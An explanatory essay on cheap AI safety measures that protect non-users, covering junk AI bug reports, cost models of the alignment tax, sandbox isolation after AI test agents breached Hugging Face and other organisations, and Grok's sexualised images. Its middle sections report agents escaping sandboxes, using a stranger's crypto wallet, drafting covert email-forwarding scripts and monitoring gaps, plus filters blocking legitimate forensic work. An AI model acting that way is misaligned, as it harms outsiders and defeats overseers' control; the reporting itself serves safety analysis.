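# Low-cost AI safety measures that protect people other than current users

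## Who is protected, who pays, and what counts as no cost

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from its systems rarer or less severe, such as training a model to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. Many measures protect users, for instance from bad medical advice. Others protect people who never use the system, and users may have to accept a slower or more cautious product for those people's safety. How much slower or more cautious depends on the measure, and in some cases the difference may be close to nothing.

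AI models can harm people who aren't using them, such as the maintainers of free software, many of whom are volunteers. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. AI models made it easy to write a plausible report without having found a flaw. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl ended the payments in January 2026 because it was getting too many worthless reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, calling the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different people report the same bugs after finding them with the same tools. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey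 that found the problem worst in large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

In a case like curl's, the person who sends the report hopes for a reward and the AI company may collect a fee. The maintainer, who had no part in that arrangement, loses an afternoon dealing with the report. LWN's account blames the people who submit the reports rather than AI, which may well be right, but the maintainer loses the time either way.

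### Users, later users and third parties

A current user is a person or firm using an AI system when its developer applies a safety measure. A later user is someone who will use a later model or rely on text or software that today's models helped make. A third party is anyone affected by a system who is neither its developer nor its user, such as curl's maintainers when they receive messages generated by someone else's chatbot.

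One person can hold several of these roles. A maintainer may use a coding assistant and also have to read other people's junk reports. Most current users will also be later users in a year or two, so a small loss now can benefit the same person later. People who are only later users cannot yet cancel a subscription or complain.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that nobody compensates these people and that market prices do not fully reflect the cost. They trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. One of their own examples is household electricity bills. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a bill increase of 27 dollars in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, and households that have never used a chatbot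 pay it too.

Externalities can also be benefits. A safety measure that spares a maintainer fifty junk reports creates a positive externality, because the maintainer gets the relief for free and the developer earns nothing by providing it.

### Three readings of "no cost"

The claim that a measure costs users nothing can mean at least three things.

- No loser: no current user ends up worse off in any respect. If somebody also gains, economists call the change a Pareto improvement.
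- Negligible average: some users lose, but the loss spread over all users is near zero.
- Net gain: users as a group gain more than they lose. This resembles what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do.

The net-gain reading counts only users' gains. If it also counted third parties' gains, it would test whether the measure is worth having at all, and a measure could pass while placing a heavy burden on users.

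An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose 100,000 people each send a model ten requests a day, and a new filter wrongly blocks one request in 10,000, or 100 a day. If each blocked request wastes 2 dollars' worth of the user's time, the total loss is 200 dollars a day, or a fifth of a cent per user. The filter passes the negligible-average reading. But suppose all 100 blocked requests come from 50 pharmacists who ask about overdoses as part of their work. Each pharmacist loses two requests in ten, worth 4 dollars a day, or 1,000 dollars over a year of 250 working days. The filter fails the no-loser reading badly. Whether it passes the net-gain reading depends on how much the other 99,950 users benefit from being spared the occasional harmful answer. If each values that at 0.3 cents a day, their gains total about 300 dollars a day and outweigh the loss, but at 0.1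 cents they total only about 100 dollars and the filter fails.

Real losses can cluster in the same way. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether safety training reduces helpfulness more for speakers of some languages than others. They compared four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model then judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss as the share of comparisons that the modified version won.

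Non-English users generally bore a higher cost. In most of the models, this was true even for Chinese, although safety training improved safety about as much in Chinese as in English. The gaps were smaller in Meta's Llama 3.3 than in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, even though the developers of those two had emphasised broad language support.

Win rate is a rough measure because it records how often an answer was worse, not how much worse. If the judge must always pick a winner, two equally good models would each win about half the time, so the gap between languages is more informative than the win rate in any one language. The prompts were also deliberately borderline, so the results do not measure the loss on ordinary requests. Still, a developer with mostly English-speaking users could report a tiny average loss while its Korean users had a noticeably worse product.

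If "no cost" means that nobody loses anything, few filters strictly qualify, because any filter that blocks anything will sometimes block the wrong thing. The practical reading is that the average loss is negligible, provided that whoever uses it also looks at the worst-hit group.

### What a measure costs per request

A rough sum for the cost to a user of one request is

$$C = fL + \Delta p + vd + q$$

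Here $f$ is the rate at which the measure adds false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. $L$ is the loss from each false refusal, $\Delta p$ is the price increase, $d$ is the added delay, $v$ is the value of a unit of the user's time, and $q$ is the quality lost in the answers the user still receives.

Researchers estimate $f$ by running a model on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, both of which Yoon and colleagues used. The rate of refusals on these prompts then has to be multiplied by the share of real requests that are borderline. If a filter blocks 5 per cent of borderline prompts and one real request in 500 is borderline, $f$ is 0.0001. A developer can also sample the requests its filter blocked in actual use and have people check them. $L$ is harder to estimate, because a user who is refused may lose ten seconds to rephrasing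 or a whole piece of work. The price of the next-best way to get the answer is a reasonable upper limit for $L$.

Delay is easy to measure but hard to value, because its effect depends on the task. A fifth of a second hardly matters in a report that takes an hour to produce, but it matters in a voice call. It also adds up to more than three minutes when an AI agent makes a thousand requests in sequence. Developers can estimate $v$ by slowing the service slightly for a random group of users and counting how many give up.

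Lost quality is the easiest term to overlook, and a developer who counts only refusals can miss it. Yoon and colleagues found that refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest of their three prompt collections. On the other two, safety training added almost no refusals in most settings, yet the judge still often preferred the stripped model's answers, mainly because they were more usable and comprehensive.

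Some invented figures give a sense of scale. If $f$ is 0.0001 and $L$ is 2 dollars, false refusals cost 0.02 cents per request. If the model's computation costs one cent and the filter adds 1 per cent to that computation (its compute overhead), passing this on in full adds 0.01 cents. A delay of 0.2 seconds, with the user's time valued at 20 dollars an hour, adds 0.11 cents. This is far more than the other two costs combined, though it overstates the loss for anyone who does something else while waiting. If the answer is worth ten cents to the user and loses 1 per cent of its quality, that adds another 0.1 cents.

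The developer pays for the filter's computation first, but may pass the cost on to users. Faivre and Cen explain that a firm that legally owes a tax may pass it on to buyers, and that how much it can pass on depends on market structure and on how buyers and sellers respond to price. The same is true of a safeguard. If every developer must run a similar filter, each request costs all of them more to serve, and prices are likely to rise. If only one does, competition keeps its prices down, and it must accept a lower profit or save elsewhere, perhaps by tightening the limits on free accounts. A one-off research cost works differently because it doesn't change the cost of serving the next request.

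*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a theoretical model of firms that pay to build products on a provider's AI model. It finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider leaves everybody's profit unchanged, because the provider recovers the money through higher access fees.

The sum omits privacy, though some safeguards require a developer to read or store conversations. Privacy belongs among the user costs, even though it has no obvious price per request. The sum also doesn't count the refusal of a harmful request as a loss, though the person making the request would disagree. Marking AI-written text raises a similar question about whether to count a user's lost chance to deceive others.

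### The alignment tax and the safety-usefulness model

AI researchers have long called part of this the alignment tax, or safety tax. It is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system, roughly one that acts as people intend, rather than an unaligned one. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the researcher Paul Christiano. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished between finding ways to get the tax paid and finding ways to reduce it.

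Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the start of 2023 when he worked at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. His rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. He also proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to match the original performance. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to write four answers for a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent (the essay gives 40, which counts all four answers as extra).

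A more common method is to compare test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. The result can be negative. Leike reports that human evaluators, using prompts from OpenAI's playground (a web page where people try out its models), on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although he cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must cost the other.

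A safeguard may also have a low tax because it does very little. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages because its safety training was not taking effect in them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) guards against mistaking a weak safeguard for a low-tax one by measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target.

The alignment tax and the user cost only partly overlap. Lost performance counts as both, because it affects users directly. Development expense is part of the alignment tax but may never reach users. Wrongly blocking a pharmacist's request is a user cost, but it may not affect a general test score because ordinary test questions rarely trigger safeguards.

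Buck Shlegeris describes a broader version of the trade-off in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer wants its AI to be useful and will give up only so much usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either improve the techniques, so that the developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or increase how much usefulness the developer will give up. The developer could give up more by adopting more safety measures or, at the extreme, by not releasing a model whose risks it cannot control.

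Suppose a developer will accept a 2 per cent loss of usefulness. One measure reduces usefulness by 1 per cent and prevents 30 units of harm; another reduces it by 2 per cent and prevents 40. The developer can adopt only one and does best with the second. If researchers halve the loss of usefulness from the second measure, the developer can adopt both and, provided their effects add up, prevent 70 units. Raising the limit to 3 per cent has the same result.

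Shlegeris considers two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a worse-behaved rival is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk, and the advocate has some power to force concessions. In that second case, "usefulness" means whatever the developer is trying to achieve, including revenue, speed and user satisfaction. The model does not fit every developer, as Shlegeris argues, but it explains the interest in low-cost measures, which take up little of a limited budget.

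### Why a nearly free measure may go undone

Developers may not adopt a measure that protects outsiders at almost no cost to users, because they still have to build it, test it and keep it working through each new release. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts how complex a technique is to implement as part of the safety tax, alongside any loss of capability, and predicts that developers will favour techniques that score low on both. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer a million dollars a year and saves third parties twenty million. If the developer gets back only 300,000 dollars in reputation and avoided lawsuits, it loses money by adopting the safeguard.

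Competition can make this worse. Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to another supplier. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a theoretical model of an AI race in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, safety is lower when the rivals are evenly matched, and it can be especially low when one has a small lead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up.

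Tsoy shows that a provider may spend too little on safety even when it has no direct rival. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot sometimes does harm, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and in the basic version the agency alone bears the resulting cost. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency separately over the access fee. The agencies then decide whether to add safety training of their own and how much to sell.

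The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, but the provider is rewarded only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. The agencies would gain collectively by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone, so no such payment is made and the provider "may underinvest".

Tsoy's formulas give a sense of the size of the gap. Where the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, the provider's investment, as a share of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is

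$$\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the provider's bargaining power and $\rho$ measures how well its safety data carries over to the agencies' tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the provider collects about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. Fees charged by the amount of text processed widen the gap. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than is best for industry profit, since each wants an edge over its competitors.

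This happens even though Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, so the shortfall comes from who gets paid. A regulator could set a minimum standard for the provider's model. In Tsoy's analysis, this never lowers the total investment in safety, though an overly strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies would also work, but the public would pay for them.

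These results are theoretical and rest on simplifying assumptions, such as near-identical firms. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more safety data steadily reduces. It mainly measures industry profit and market welfare, but its welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and neither measure includes harm to third parties. An agency whose chatbot misleads a customer at least loses some business, which gives it a reason to pay for a safer AI model. Curl's maintainers pay no access fee and have no business to take elsewhere, so the hours they lose give the provider even less reason to act.

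## Isolating dangerous AI tests from the internet

Curl's maintainers lose time because other people use an AI product. In 2026, AI models also harmed outsiders during testing or training, when no customer was using them. Developers can prevent this kind of harm without changing the product.

Developers test what a model can do before they decide how to release it. In a cybersecurity test, the model usually works as an agent, running programs and taking a long series of actions with little human direction. Its task is to break into software that the testers have set up as a target. Developers may switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, to find out the most it can do. They run the agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have no uncontrolled contact with the outside world. If the sandbox has a route to the internet, the agent can attack the computers of people who never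 agreed to take part.

### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI researchers share models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026).

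The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so the break-in didn't improve their results. They carried on because they had misjudged how the scoring worked.

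Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. It knew that a system of autonomous agents was responsible, but did not yet know which model powered it or who was running it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity inside the company's network, which the same agents had attacked. The next day OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were the source.

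Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, a technical report, and the other was an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Much of what went wrong happened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain internet access it wasn't supposed to have. When agents caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not grasp the significance of the May incident.

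### What the victims lost

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts). The AI agents accessed five customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), although Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

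Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. These false refusals came at a very bad time, so they are an example of a large loss $L$ in the cost formula. Hugging Face nevertheless said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

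During the attack, OpenAI's agents also used four accounts on four other online services. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Some agents had written messages to one another on public wiki pages, which then had to be cleaned up. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting, describes two more cases from June. In one, an agent found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In the other, an agent that was supposed to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data.

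OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach is the most severe case it has found, so most of the others were presumably smaller. It reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked, so third parties seem to have borne nearly all the harm outside the company.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission during research or testing. Tom's Guide reports that all three companies traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

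In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, accidentally gave one of them internet access. The model exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company or explained what the model changed. A developer that hires outside testers therefore has to make sure that the testers' sandboxes, as well as its own, are cut off from the internet.

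Meta stressed that its model had not escaped from a sandbox. At OpenAI there was a barrier, and the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Trying to open an outside web page from inside Irregular's test before starting it would probably have revealed the mistake, but the same check at OpenAI might have found nothing wrong. Incidents like these help identify low-cost safety measures because each one points to a step that might have prevented it.

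Testing AI agents on a copy of a website is evidently no substitute for disconnecting them from the internet. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, describes an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company told its agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the mathematics test involved. The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents got back to the real one.

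### The cheap measures

Real network separation means that the test machine has no route to the internet, rather than a filtered route or an instruction not to use one. Testers copy in the software the agent needs before the test. The benefit is unusually easy to establish, since an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot break into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes and arranging its network so that a single failure does not open a route to the internet. In October it also barred internet access when training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

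A check before each run can be as simple as trying to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox. OpenAI now also has teams of agents look for ways out. They found several, which the company says it has closed, and the work also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known that the bug was a security problem and no new version had come out. Updated versions are now available, so OpenAI's efforts to contain its own models have made even people who have never used its products a little safer.

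Good logs show which test produced which traffic, but someone or something has to read them. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, uses tools in training or testing.

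Testers can also leave a monitor on while they measure what a model can do without safeguards, because a monitor that only watches, and alerts a person when something looks wrong, doesn't change the result. They can't leave on all the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI reran its test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

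A contact for victims would be an address where an organisation under attack could send its evidence to someone able to search the developer's logs for a match. OpenAI has mostly searched its own records and notified the organisations it finds there, which means victims have to wait until the developer notices the attack.

No developer appears to have published figures on how much isolation costs or how much it slows research. In July OpenAI said that its tighter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and a month later it referred to "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures in either statement, and the second also covers much more drastic steps than isolation. The extra monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI says it is spending significantly more on it.

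Whatever isolation costs in total, little of that should reach users. Of the terms in the formula for user cost, isolating a test can raise only the price, because it adds no false refusals, delay or loss of quality. If, hypothetically, isolation and monitoring cost a developer 20 million dollars a year and it served 500 billion requests in that time, passing on the whole cost would add 0.004 cents to the price of each request. Someone who made ten requests a day would pay about 15 cents more a year.

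The measures can still fail. In September, after OpenAI had announced its new controls, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

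Isolation also does little about agents that need outside connections to do their work. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. An email assistant can't work without access to email, so its developer has to rely on permissions and monitoring instead.

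Developers have adopted these measures voluntarily so far, but California wants a court to make OpenAI adopt them. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a community or many people). The suit would force OpenAI to set up secure testing environments and monitoring, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims by late November.

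Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and mentions more than 80 incidents, so if the court counted each incident as one violation by both, the penalties would total roughly $400,000. That is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company OpenAI's size. His request that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations could matter far more. Another approach is strict liability, under which a developer pays for such harm however careful it was.

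### Paused training and delayed models

OpenAI's other responses were much more expensive. It stopped the tests, shut away the research model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety work. Engineers who had been building new models now worked on security. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

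The September incident led to another pause, which covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the same month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

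None of this took existing models away from people who were using ChatGPT at the time, but they may have had to wait longer for better ones. A pause in training can delay the next release, and shelving a finished model certainly does, so the burden falls on later users.

This cost could easily exceed the cost of isolation. If a new model is worth 5 dollars a month more to a user than the old one, an 11-day delay costs that user about 1.80 dollars, roughly twelve times the 15 cents a year in the invented example above. A pause in training may delay a release by fewer days than the pause lasts, since engineers can do other work in the meantime. But if better isolation in May would have made even one of the pauses unnecessary, it would probably have benefited users as well as outsiders.

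How much of the delay OpenAI could have avoided this way is uncertain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI might have slowed down because of the evidence about Astra even if its agents had never left their sandbox.

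### Tracing an attack to its source

Most investigations of AI attacks will probably be harder than Hugging Face's. The company noticed the attack while the evidence was fresh and had recorded more than 17,000 events. With the help of AI models, its staff reconstructed the sequence in hours instead of the usual days. Even so, a week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery of its source. Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had done on its machines, but OpenAI held the records that linked the agents to a test.

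OpenAI discovered partly by luck that its agents were behind the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out a chronology based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It made the connection only when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

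Incidents can take months to discover when the victim notices nothing unusual. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for traces of AI agents in its systems and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, adds that the agents also sent the foundation's sites millions of automated queries, which may have led to an outage in May. The foundation found in 2025 that bots generated 65 per cent of its most resource-intensive traffic, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's agents contributed to the outage.

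OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases and expects the work to take months. According to California's complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, only 27 of which it had made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number of people harmed could be far from either figure, since a single incident may affect nobody or thousands.

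The victim of a test sometimes has to rely on the tester to identify the model involved. Epoch AI logged 36,411 requests from Trajectory Labs' agents in three hours and received 487 messages through a channel it set up for the agents to write to its staff. It could not independently confirm which model had sent them. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

People can also blame AI for harm it did not cause. In November, a series of technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American air traffic. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was responsible, though Mullin was 98 per cent sure that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports more ordinary causes: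 a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan and a router installation at the aviation agency. Complete records of its agents' activity could help a developer confirm or rule out such suspicions.

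## Blocking sexualised images of real people

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Anyone could trace the images to Grok because its account posted them publicly, often in reply to the post with the original photograph. Safeguards against this have little downside for most users, but xAI introduced several of them only after the images had spread.

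### The episode on X

xAI also owns the social network X, where anyone can address Grok in a post. In summer 2025 the company added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Desmarais (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Just before Christmas came a button for editing any image on the platform, according to an AFP report carried by Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

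Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" on 5 January about an altered picture of herself.

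According to DW, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 8 January to stop anonymous users from abusing them. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X said it would also stop Grok from generating such images on its platform in countries where they are illegal. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images the next day.

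Regulators had already intervened. Ofcom, which regulates British media, contacted X on 5 January, demanded a reply by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. India said on 11 January that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after its complaints, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis.

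That investigation has not yet produced a finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

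### Counting the images

Every published total is an estimate. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, which they called a conservative estimate.

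The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in an 11-day period that began on 29 December. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these results.

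With a sample that large, the overall share of 65 per cent has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more when a category is rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 would add about 20 false cases to the 101, unless somebody checked each flagged image.

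The Center's estimate of 23,338 images of child sexual abuse is the middle of a range, although Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

The Center also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who edited their own pictures, though these were probably a small minority. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, including ordinary questions as well as requests for images. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of cases the person replying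 had not written the original post.

Other estimates differ widely. A researcher cited by Fortune (2026) estimated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, an estimate Copyleaks called conservative. The Center's total averages 190 a minute, but it covers the whole surge and counts images regardless of consent. The number of victims is unknown because one person may appear in many images.

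### What changed after the restrictions

The best before-and-after evidence comes from AI Forensics, the European non-profit that published Bouchaud's report. Bouchaud used a Google Gemini model to classify 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal clothing. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions, though a sample that small could be off by ten percentage points. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

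Most of that drop came before X announced its new rules on 14 January. Charging for the tool would reduce the number of images, but it doesn't obviously explain why a smaller share of them were sexualised. xAI may have added filters before it announced them, or the craze may have been fading. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these effects.

The change was less clear outside X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than its account on X. Desmarais reports that the overwhelming majority of the 2,000 conversations it examined on 19 January contained nudity or sexual activity. That finding does not show how many of the people depicted were real. xAI also restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service, according to Ofcom. But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said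 the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Months after xAI's promises, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised images among public Grok links, including photorealistic pictures of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Nobody appears to have measured how many people moved from Grok to other companies' tools, but such tools were easy to find. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them, including 46 women. That count includes leftover search results and pages that advertise image tools beside a politician's name. Manipulated images of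 eight members, all women, were still online.

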